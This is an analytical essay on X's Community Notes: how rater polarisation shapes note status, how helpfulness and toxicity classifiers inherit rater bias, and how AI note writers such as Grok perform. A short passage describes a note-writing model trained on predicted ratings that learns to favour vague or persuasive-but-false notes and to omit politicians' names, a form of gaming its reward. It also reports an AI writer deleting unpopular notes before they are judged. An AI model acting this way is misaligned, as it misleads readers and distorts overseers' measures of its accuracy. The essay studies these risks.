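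These scores don't measure party loyalty directly, because they also depend on which notes a person rates. Suppose someone rates 60 notes on Republicans' posts and 40 on Democrats' posts, and approves 80 percent of each. The first set produces 48 Democratic and 12 Republican signals, and the second produces 32 Republican and 8 Democratic signals. The score is (44 − 56) / 100, or −0.12, although the person treated both parties identically. A slightly negative median is therefore compatible with even-handed raters. The same effect doesn't easily explain why the most active people lean the other way, unless they choose very different notes. Part of their apparent polarisation could still be statistical, because more ratings per person make each score less noisy, which makes two existing camps look more distinct.

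Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters and reran the algorithm. When they removed just ten people out of 1.3 million, 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (3 percent) lost that status, and 7,768 Not Helpful notes lost theirs. Those ten people had therefore helped to publish the 4,587 notes, which shows that the most active raters can add to coverage as well as block it.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the raters' politics from that of the amount of data they provide. A useful comparison would remove the same number of ratings from randomly chosen people. The researchers also let every note change status, while X normally locks notes after 14 days. The figures show how sensitive the algorithm is, but on the live platform most old notes would have kept their status.

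### When silence is the better choice

The main argument for the bridging rule is that a correction only works if people trust it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research in which community notes earned more trust than warnings from professional fact-checkers, and Nudo and colleagues report that people across the political spectrum generally see such notes as more trustworthy. If X published notes that only one party liked, supporters of the other party might dismiss all notes, including the ones about scams. This concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect because the research compares notes with expert labels. Testing it would require comparing a system that shows only notes that both sides agree on with one that also shows disputed notes.

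The rule also withholds notes that are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston was from 2017. The clip actually showed a protest held that October. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. In Los Angeles, the eight notes that defended the false rumour failed along with the 51 that corrected it.

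Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Engadget that notes are so effective "because of their quality". They do seem to have a large effect on individual posts. EconoTimes cites a study in *Nature Communications* in which displaying a note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2 percent on average. The same study estimated that notes reduced total engagement across the system by only 14.9 percent, and it found less impact on political material. Displaying notes selectively may help keep the effect on individual posts large, but it also limits the effect across the system.

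How much agreement a platform should require depends on how much harm a wrong note does compared with the good an accurate one does. If a wrong note does four times as much harm as an accurate note does good, publishing a group of disputed notes is worthwhile when more than 80 percent of them are accurate. In Los Angeles, 51 of the 60 notes (85 percent) debunked the rumour, so publishing them all would have been better than publishing none. If a wrong note did nine times as much harm, the threshold would be 90 percent, and publishing none would have been better. The Los Angeles rumour was unusually easy to check, and if Poynter's description of the 2024 notes is typical, most disputed election notes would fall far below both thresholds.

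Platforms could use fact-checkers to decide which disputed notes to publish. Chuai and colleagues suggest that professional fact-checkers take the lead on politically charged posts, and DiResta also supports using notes to complement fact-checking. A platform could send fact-checkers only the notes that have many ratings and a clear split, starting with those on the most widely viewed posts. In Los Angeles, one check of the county's results would have settled all 60 notes. But somebody has to choose the fact-checkers, and many of the people who rejected the notes would probably reject the fact-checkers too.

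## Training a helpfulness classifier on the results

A helpfulness classifier takes a post and a proposed note and predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Developers want one because human ratings are slow and most notes never get a decision. They usually train it on notes that already have one.

The best-documented case uses the COMMUNITYNOTES dataset by Xing and colleagues, which leaves out undecided notes. Of its 104,966 posts, 58,569 are in English. The researchers used 70 percent of the posts for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. The models received only the text of the post and the note, with no information about who rated the note or how the ratings split.

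The best model for English, Mistral-7B, reached an F1 score of 0.920, and the best one for other languages, Llama 3.1, reached 0.928. F1 combines precision, the share of notes the model labels Helpful that really have that status, with recall, the share of all Helpful notes that the model identifies.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model finds 90 of 100 Helpful notes and wrongly labels 10 other notes Helpful, its precision and recall are both 0.90, and so is its F1.

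About two-thirds of the notes in the dataset are Helpful, so a program that labeled every note Helpful would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.80. A score of 0.92 is therefore less impressive than it looks if it refers to the Helpful label, but Xing and colleagues don't say whether they averaged it over both labels. The training clearly helped, though, because versions of Mistral and Llama without it scored only 0.761 and 0.636 on the English notes.

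### What a high score shows

The same raters and rule produced the labels for both the training notes and the test notes. A high score therefore shows that the model's predictions match the judgments of X's raters, whether or not those raters are biased.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 notes, of which 600 are labelled Helpful and 400 Not Helpful. Sixty of the 400 are accurate notes that raters rejected because the notes embarrassed party A. A model that reproduces every label, including the 60 mistakes, gets an F1 of 1. A fairer model that classifies every note correctly labels 660 notes Helpful, so its precision is 600/660 and its F1 is only 0.95.

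A single average can also hide poor performance on one group. If a model is right about 95 percent of 900 ordinary notes but only 65 percent of 100 notes that correct one party, its overall accuracy is still 92 percent. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) cite a real example in *Jury Learning* from toxicity detection, which means finding rude or hateful comments. A classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

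Some evidence suggests that the note classifiers learned about quality as well as popularity. Xing and colleagues tested them on a different task, identifying evidence too incomplete to settle a claim. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.808, compared with 0.904 for the same kind of model trained on that task. The classifiers' most frequently predicted reason was missing key points, which is the correct reason for incomplete evidence. But this doesn't rule out a political slant, since a model can detect missing evidence and still rate notes lower for mentioning a certain politician.

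In their ethics statement, Xing and colleagues write that community ratings may reflect social, cultural or political biases and that their models inevitably inherit them. They advise against using the predictions to moderate or suppress content automatically, and recommend them only as a guide for human reviewers. They don't measure how large the inherited bias is, and no published study appears to have measured political bias in any note-helpfulness classifier. Peters (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that political bias can enter algorithms in some of the same ways as racial and gender bias, but that social norms against it are weaker. Those weaker norms may be one reason so few people have tested for it.

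### Skewed labels and missing notes

Random mistakes by raters damage a model much less than one-sided ones. If raters wrongly reject one accurate note in ten at random, nothing in the notes' wording predicts the rejections, and they will mostly have little effect on a model trained on enough examples. If the wrong rejections instead fall mainly on notes that correct one party's politicians, those politicians' names predict rejection, and the model can use the names to lower a note's score.

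The bridging rule prevents some one-sided labels because a single camp can't easily publish a note. But it still makes mistakes, especially when people mostly rate notes that lean their own way, as Truong and colleagues found in their simulations. A classifier would learn from the wrongly published notes as good examples, and most of the wrongly withheld notes would be missing from its data.

Missing notes are probably the bigger problem. Most notes on X stay undecided, and the most divisive ones are especially likely to. One reason is a detail of X's scoring that Xing and colleagues describe. A note becomes Not Helpful if its intercept is below this cut-off:

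−0.05 − 0.8 × (size of the note factor, ignoring its sign)

The more a note divides raters, the lower its intercept has to be for it to become Not Helpful. Suppose 22 percent of each of two opposing groups like a note. In the simplified formula used earlier, with a global mean of 0.30, its intercept is −0.08 and its factor is zero, so it becomes Not Helpful. If 44 percent of one group and nobody in the other like a note, its intercept is also −0.08, but its factor is 0.22. This lowers its cut-off to about −0.23, so the note stays undecided and never enters the dataset. X also returns a note to undecided if the algorithm can't find two reasons to display with its status, which may keep notes out of the dataset when their raters disagree about what is wrong with them.

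The classifier is therefore trained and tested mostly on notes that the two camps don't disagree about. In use, it would also have to score notes like the 60 about the Los Angeles vote count, and its F1 is very weak evidence of how well it would do on those.

Notes can also be undecided because few people rated them, and dropping these can distort the data in a different way. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 18.0 percent of the human notes became Helpful and 4.1 percent Not Helpful. For notes by a language model, the figures were 13.1 and 1.1 percent, although the average helpfulness scores were similar. The AI notes came later and collected fewer ratings, which X's algorithm penalises. If the undecided notes were dropped, 92 percent of the remaining AI notes would be Helpful, compared with 81 percent of the human ones. A classifier trained on the remaining notes could learn to favour the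 AI's writing style because of differences in when notes were posted and how many ratings they collected.

### Names, outlets and other shortcuts

A classifier can learn a partisan pattern without data on anyone's party if the text contains words that go along with party, such as the names of politicians and news outlets.

The clearest measurement of this comes from Poland, where Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited a model from their own lab that scores how positive a text is, from 0 to 100 (*High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*). They entered the names of 24 well-known politicians, which should all score as neutral. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6, and the names of ruling-party politicians tended to score lowest.

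Plisiecki and colleagues found that party and gender together explained 66.5 percent of the variation in the scores for politicians' names alone. This figure overstates the pattern, because five predictors fitted to only 22 politicians will explain some of the variation by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the figure to 54.7 percent. Fewer than one in a hundred random reshufflings of the scores would produce a pattern this strong.

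The team then removed every training text that mentioned these politicians and trained the model again. The corrected figure fell to 24.0 percent for names alone and to zero for names inside sentences. Some of the remaining bias may come from texts they couldn't remove. The most frequently mentioned politician was Jarosław Kaczyński, and the data still contained tweets about his twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party.

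This shows that the training texts gave the model a slant, but not that the people who labelled them were biased. Tweets about a ruling party may be angrier than others, and the raters may have scored them correctly. A low score for someone's name has the same effect on that person whether or not the raters were biased.

The same audit would work for a note classifier and needs no raters. The auditor enters the ballot note twice, changing only the party of the official who made the false claim, and repeats this for several hundred notes. If the scores differ consistently, the classifier is using party as a shortcut. Replacing politicians' names with neutral labels such as "Politician 1" would remove part of the problem and still let the model check whether the post and the note are about the same person. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, a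 follow-up to the Polish study, tests a related remedy on the same 24 politicians. Hiding names also removes useful information, though, because some notes are helpful because they say who a person is.

Cited outlets are harder to hide, because a good source is one of the best reasons to trust a note. *Request a Note* found that notes on X cite more left-leaning websites than right-leaning ones. A classifier therefore gets more examples of how raters treat left-leaning sources, and may judge notes with right-leaning sources less reliably. Solovev and Pröllochs found that a source's leaning had only a small effect on ratings, but a model could still use it as a shortcut when the rest of a note gives few clues. Models that detect misinformation have a similar weakness. *Yesterday's News* (2024) tested several, found that they made more errors on publishers with more extreme politics, and concluded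 that they discriminate against publishers of one political group.

### When raters call a note biased

Raters on X can give "opinion, speculation or bias" or "argumentative or biased" as a reason for rejecting a note. Xing and colleagues also trained their models to predict these reasons. If partisans tick "biased" whenever a note hurts their side, a model will learn to label accurate notes as biased. A reviewer who sees "argumentative or biased" next to a low score could easily mistake it for a neutral finding.

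The models also predicted some reasons much more accurately than others. DeBERTa-large, the best of the smaller models at this task, had an F1 of 0.658 for "argumentative or biased" but only 0.345 for "incorrect". The "argumentative or biased" label had almost twice as many examples, which may explain part of the gap. But a model can often detect an argumentative tone from the text alone, while it usually needs outside facts to detect an error in a note. Rejections based on tone may therefore influence the classifier more than rejections based on errors.

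Xing and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write a definition of each reason from 40 sample notes, then improved the definitions with an automated search. Giving the definitions to an untrained Llama model raised its F1 from 0.636 to 0.785. Because the definitions come from rated notes, they could turn the raters' habits into written rules. People can at least read and object to written rules, which they can't do with the numbers inside a trained model.

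### What toxicity classifiers learned from their raters

Researchers have studied raters' influence on models much more closely in toxicity detection. The task differs from judging notes, since a comment can be offensive whether or not it is true. But developers train both kinds of classifier on labels that combine several people's opinions.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post (two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters). The researchers also asked about the raters' beliefs, including their attitudes to race and free speech.

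Conservatives in the first study rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44). The ratings correlated more strongly with raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). In the second study, conservatives gave higher offensiveness ratings to posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on such ratings could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

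The team then compared the ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, but at only 0.17 with those of people who scored low. On posts in African American English, the scores were closer to women's ratings than to men's, and closer to those of people with traditional values.

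The racist-beliefs result is weak. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the comparison "merely a pilot study". It may also have a simpler explanation. If people who score low on the scale rated nearly all these posts as very racist, their ratings would vary little and so would correlate weakly with anything. The evidence that the raters differed is much stronger than the evidence that Perspective copied one group of them.

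Any slant in Perspective could have spread in many ways. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers on or using the tool. In 29, researchers used it to filter language models' training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate such models. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but that won't change models already trained on data Perspective filtered.

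Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested what happens when different groups label the same training data in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people from neither group. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments, producing 382,500 annotations.

On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4 percent lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and the difference from the African American pool was not significant. Yet on more than 12 percent of comments, each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two random groups of five people would also differ. But 71 percent of the comments with such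 differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed. The differences went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the averages. An auditor who compared only how often Democrats and Republicans approve of notes could miss a large disagreement in the same way.

The researchers then trained one model on each pool's labels. The table shows each model's AUC on three test sets:

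| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck (hate speech) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Of the three new models, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. Ordinary crowd workers labeled Civil Comments, so a model scores higher on that test by agreeing with them. Each pool had only one model, so chance in training could also explain some of the smaller gaps. The study tested identity and not party, but its lesson for COMMUNITYNOTES is that the choice of test labels can determine which pool appears to produce the best model.

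*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a comment targeted with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic. Shifting all outsiders' ratings by the same amount would therefore bring them closer to group members' ratings for some groups and further away for others.

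### Models trained on Democrats and on Republicans

The closest experiment on party affiliation is *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025), which collected YouTube comments on LGBTQ-related news videos from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant. The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each group's labels and ran all three models on 50,000 new comments from each channel.

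They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

| | Human raters | Models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The models agree with each other more than the people did, probably because training smooths out the quirks of individual raters. But the Republican model still differs more from the other two than they differ from each other. This is good evidence that a model can learn a group's labelling habits and apply them to comments that no rater has seen.

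Politics explains only part of the gap between a kappa of 0.57 and perfect agreement, however. The Democratic and independent models reach only 0.67, and two models trained on different Democrats might not do much better. The difference of about 0.10 between the pairs of models is a better rough estimate of the disagreement specific to the Republican labels.

Even that may not be only a difference in attitude. One comment cheered on Americans for turning against the brewer Anheuser-Busch over trans issues. A Republican rater labelled it positive, while the other two raters labelled it negative. Pofcher and colleagues cite such cases as examples of an anti-trans stance, but the rater may also have taken "positive" to mean that the comment's tone was cheerful. The same confusion could arise on X if raters disagree about what "helpful" means.

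The team also had three language models label the comments without first training the models on them. GPT-4o-mini matched 59.6 percent of the Democrats' labels, 58.6 percent of the independents' and 55.2 percent of the Republicans'. The order was the same for Llama and Mistral. Pofcher and colleagues suggest that these models lean towards the views of Democrats and independents. But if Republican raters differ more among themselves, their labels would be harder for any model to predict. Having two or more Republicans label each comment would have shown whether they do. The three models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from these figures how current models would do.

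When the researchers trained a fourth model on the majority label, they dropped the 11.3 percent of comments on which all three raters disagreed. Like the removal of undecided notes, this excluded some of the most contested examples.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Including undecided notes in the training data would give a note classifier contested examples to learn from. It is better to include only those with enough ratings, perhaps 30, and use the note factor to separate divisive notes from mediocre ones, than to keep them all as a third label. That label would mix notes that divided people with notes that nobody read, and a model that always answered "undecided" would be right about 85 percent of the time. The filtering requires X's original files, and fact-checkers would still have to label a sample of the divisive notes for accuracy.

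A trainer can also balance the raters by giving each side the same total weight, which has the same benefits and drawbacks as a group-balanced average. If 90 ratings come from one side and 10 from the other, the result is only as precise as an ordinary average of 36 ratings. Balancing also can't correct a prejudice that both sides share.

Another option is to replace the status with the share of raters who found the note helpful. The ballot note's target is then 0.65, which sets it apart from a note that everyone liked. During training, the model gives the note a probability p, and the training procedure tries to make this penalty small:

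penalty = −0.65 × log(p) − 0.35 × log(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p is 0.65, so the model learns to predict how much support a note will get. Undecided notes can stay in the data because every rated note has a share. Shares based on few ratings are unreliable, though. If the true share is 65 percent, the typical error is about 21 percentage points with five ratings and 5 points with a hundred, so a trainer should give more weight to notes with more ratings.

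The share also doesn't show who disagreed. A note that 65 percent of each group liked would have the same target as the ballot note, which split the groups, so a model trained on shares can't distinguish divisive notes from those with moderate support in both groups.

Jury learning keeps that information by predicting each rater separately. Gordon and colleagues built their system for toxicity, using 107,620 comments with five labels each from a pool of 17,280 people. It works as follows:

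1. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represent its content.
2. A second network combines these with what the system has learned about one rater and the groups that the rater belongs to, and predicts that person's rating from 0 to 4.
3. The operator specifies a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives.
4. The system picks twelve matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

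On comments it hadn't seen, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version that knew only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership alone provided only about a third of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from learning how individuals rate, which is a reason not to treat all Republicans or all Democrats as one rater. The system also narrowed the differences between groups. The ordinary classifier's error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the new system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

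Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data, and they changed 14 percent of the classifications. The moderators left the shares of liberals and conservatives almost unchanged, so the 14 percent figure is weak evidence of what political balancing would do.

A jury of six people from each camp would give the ballot note about 57.5 percent support. To reach a cut-off of 70 percent, the note would need eight of the twelve jurors to come from the group that likes it. Gordon and colleagues' system can automatically find the jury make-up at which a verdict changes. A platform could then see that the verdict depends on who is on the jury, and would have to defend its choice of jurors openly. In an ordinary classifier, that choice is made by whoever happened to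 rate the training data.

The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data about the raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists datasets that keep every individual label, and several record the raters' politics, including an Indonesian one that records their presidential vote. But these datasets deal with toxicity and hate speech, and they tend to have few labels per text. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which predicts ratings from people's backgrounds, had only about four to six raters per text. X has many ratings per note but no information about the raters' politics. A trainer could balance juries using the positions that X's software infers from past ratings, but those juries might not be balanced on religion, language or trust in institutions.

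A cheaper method uses a language model to estimate each group's opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), the model reads a comment and a description of a demographic group, then estimates what percentage of that group would call the comment toxic. The same method would work for estimating what percentage of Republicans or Democrats would call a note helpful, and it wouldn't need each person's past ratings. But the estimates could rest on stereotypes. If language models also predict Republicans' labels less accurately, as the older models in Pofcher and colleagues' study did, a simulated jury with equal numbers from each party could still represent one party better than the other. Before relying on such a jury, a platform would have to compare the model's estimates with ratings from real members of both parties, including on the notes that divide them most.

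## Using models to write, rank or withhold notes

A platform can use models trained on past ratings to write notes, choose which notes raters see first, withhold notes before anyone rates them, or lower the reach of a post. Errors generally do users more harm at each successive step. Raters can vote down a bad draft, but if a model withholds a good note, they never see it. Lowering a post's reach affects its author and readers even if nobody writes a note.

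| Use | Cost of an error | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Raters waste time on a bad note, or approve a wrong one | In operation on X |
| Ordering notes for raters | A good note waits longer | X favours writers with a good record; ranking each note by a model's prediction is only a proposal |
| Withholding notes | Raters and readers never see a good note | In operation on X, for AI-written notes |
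| Lowering a post's reach | Fewer people see a post that may be accurate | Not part of Meta's or TikTok's programs |

### AI note writers on X

An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes. X announced the feature in July 2025, and Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reported that the accounts would begin in a test mode. X accepted the first one that September. Outside developers can run their own writers. X labels their notes as AI-generated on the rating form, and human ratings still determine which notes the public sees.

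*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the seven months to March 2026, or 7.4 percent of the total. Of these, 18.0 percent reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8 percent for AI notes and 5.7 percent for human notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program at X, reports that by June X's own account, the Community Writer, was proposing 41 percent of all notes and 52 percent of those that reached Helpful status.

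R Street's comparison probably overstates how well AI writers do relative to people. X gives the AI writers lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, human notes on the same posts as the AI notes reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes in general. The choice of posts may therefore explain much of the difference R Street found.

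R Street also reports that 88.8 percent of decided AI notes were Helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of decided human notes. These figures exclude undecided notes. The Community Writer also deletes many unpopular notes before they can become Not Helpful. If it was already doing so in those months, that would have raised the AI figure.

The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. Raters gave this reason in 50.6 percent of their Not Helpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. One AI note accurately stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Such notes waste raters' time, but the public rarely sees them.

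### Choosing drafts with simulated raters

A developer can use past ratings without changing the language model that writes the notes, by generating many drafts and picking the most promising. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, tried this on posts whose existing notes were all undecided. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts, each combining information from some of the existing notes.
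2. The system picks a random jury from X's past raters. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings predicts how each juror would rate each draft, using the text, the juror's leniency and the juror's rater factor.
3. X's bridging formula turns the predicted ratings into a note intercept.
4. The system discards drafts that are too long, argue or speculate, or add new links. It then picks the remaining draft with the highest score.

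In step 2, the network assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the system picks one at random according to these probabilities. Always choosing the most likely rating would produce too many Helpful verdicts.

For 70 percent of posts with several notes, the simulated jury picked the note that X's real raters scored highest. This fell to 49 percent for posts with more than three notes. The researchers then asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernotes 75.2 percent of the time. In a second survey, 20 people preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen drafts by the same language model 61.5 percent of the time. The simulated jury therefore helped, but a good part of the benefit seems to come from having a language model combine the notes.

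The test also used only favourable posts, those where the simulated jury gave the Supernote a score above 0.40, X's cut-off for Helpful, and ranked it above the best existing note. Participants' ratings gave the Supernotes an average score of only 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. Each note had only about five ratings, but an average over 100 posts is more reliable, and it suggests that the jury's scores were too high. This often happens when a system picks the highest of 100 uncertain predictions, because some drafts are chosen thanks to errors in their favour.

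The network also represents each juror by only two numbers, leniency and rater factor. It would therefore predict identical ratings from two people with the same numbers, even if one belonged to a religious minority that the note misrepresented.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues propose using predicted ratings to train the writing model itself. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce similar outputs if the reward was high. Applied to notes, the procedure has four steps:

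1. The language model drafts a note for a post.
2. A reward model, trained on past ratings, predicts how various kinds of raters would rate the draft.
3. The system combines these predictions into the note intercept that the draft could expect from X's formula.
4. The system uses that intercept as the reward and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

Developers can later use real ratings of the resulting notes to improve the reward model. Predicting individual ratings first, instead of predicting the final score directly, lets developers see which raters are likely to find a draft unhelpful.

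The ballot note's split support gives it an intercept of 0.275 in the simplified formula, which would be its reward. The model might instead draft a vaguer note: "Officials are still processing ballots. Rejecting some of them is a normal part of an election." If the reward model predicted 76 percent support for this draft in one group and 74 percent in the other, the reward would be 0.45. Training would favour the vaguer draft, although it omits that the county rejected 310 ballots rather than 9,000.

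Li and colleagues expect a system that only maximises the predicted score to settle quickly on "a safe, bland optimum". They worry that uniform AI notes could crowd out more expressive human ones, and suggest also rewarding drafts that use a new style or line of research.

Li and colleagues' warning about polished but wrong notes is more serious, because a false note that persuades both sides earns the same reward as a true one. They expect the problem to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. As one remedy, they propose having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can see possible flaws before they vote. A developer could also withhold the reward from any draft that fails an accuracy check, as long as the check doesn't rely on the same ratings.

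A reward model can pick up rater bias just as a classifier can. If it predicts that one political camp will reject notes naming that camp's politicians, a language model trained with it will learn to leave the names out or write about something else.

X already does something similar. The Community Writer uses CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they don't describe the reward, so it isn't clear how closely it follows the proposal. They also don't report results by raters' political viewpoint.

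### Do both sides prefer AI notes?

The best evidence on that question comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, an experiment by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini assessed whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer skipped 29.0 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence.

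The researchers compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They grouped the raters by rater factor, counting those below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
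| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each rater's leniency and each note's general appeal. Ratings are on X's scale from 0 to 1. Neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human-written notes. Among right-leaning raters, this advantage was 0.086 smaller, which makes it close to zero.

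The unadjusted percentages still show right-leaning raters favouring AI notes by about 6 points. These percentages weight every note equally, however few ratings it has, while the model's estimate of the difference between groups gives more weight to heavily rated notes. Under both methods, the advantage of AI notes is smallest among right-leaning raters, but its size differs.

For raters further from the centre, a version of the model that uses the exact rater factor predicts that AI notes lead human notes by 0.100 at −0.5 and by 0.013 at +0.5. At −0.7 AI notes still lead by 0.07, but at +0.7 human notes lead by 0.05.

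The overall advantage is also modest by other measures. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged a score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. By X's own scores, the AI note scored higher in 52.3 percent of pairs of notes on the same post, but in only 46.4 percent when every post counted equally. Raters who found fault with a note ticked "incorrect" about as often for AI notes as for human ones (24.0 against 22.6 percent). They ticked "argumentative or biased" less often for AI notes (15.4 against 22.3 percent), so the AI writer's strength seems to be its tone more than its accuracy.

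### Why right-leaning raters might differ

The researchers adjusted for the notes' length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity, and the difference between left and right stayed the same. These features could still be the cause, because the model assumed that each one affects all raters equally. It couldn't show, for example, if extra links impressed people on the left more than people on the right.

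The choice of sources is a plausible explanation. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, against 1.6 percent of human notes. The figures were 4.2 and 1.1 percent for the BBC, and 3.9 and 0.7 percent for the fact-checking site Snopes. People cited posts on X more often, in 18.7 percent of notes against the AI's 4.2 percent. If right-leaning raters trust established news outlets less, they would see less benefit in the AI's sourcing. The researchers estimated how citing particular websites relates to ratings, but again only for all raters together.

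The human and AI notes may also take different sides. R Street Institute found that AI writers only label posts as misleading, probably because X's interface allows nothing else, while 17.6 percent of human notes say that the post is not misleading. Li and Bakker don't mention excluding such notes. If their AI writer worked mostly on posts by right-leaning accounts, some human notes but no AI notes would have defended those posts and pleased right-leaning raters. Restricting the comparison to posts that had both human and AI notes barely changed the results, but it wouldn't remove this difference.

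Raters may be reacting to the AI label itself, and that reaction could vary with politics. Only X could test this properly, by hiding the label from a random group of raters. Anyone can check the other explanations with public data. They would let the effect of each source vary with the rater factor, and compare only notes that call a post misleading, separately for each party's posts.

### When contributors revise the AI's draft

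On 5 February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note when someone requests one, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions, from the first three months.

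The last versions scored higher than the first drafts, but only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. If the 1.8 percent counts every version separately, at most about 3.3 percent of the posts got a Helpful collaborative note. A shortage of raters is one likely reason, since the median collaborative note had 5, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5 percent had no other proposed note.

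Participants were more politically polarised than other raters and much more active, with an average of 936 past ratings against 252. When Grok adopted at least one suggestion, the note's score improved by 0.034 less if anyone making suggestions had a rater factor above 0.5 or below -0.5. This estimate is based on 285 revisions, and the more partisan contributors may have worked on more divisive notes. Some of the general improvement could also be luck, because notes with unusually low first scores would tend to score higher the next time even without a better text. The study has no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without human suggestions.

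Grok also filters the feedback. It at least partly adopted 37.7 percent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgement and 4 percent of those that objected to using AI. This filtering may be sensible, but an auditor should check whether Grok treats suggestions from the left and right the same when they are equally well sourced.

### Choosing what raters see first

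X already gives some notes priority based on who wrote them. It sends contributors rating notifications sooner for notes by "top writers", whose Helpful notes must outnumber their Not Helpful ones by at least ten. In June 2026, 3.5 percent of active human writers qualified. Ranking by past success disadvantages people who write about subjects on which accurate notes seldom win agreement.

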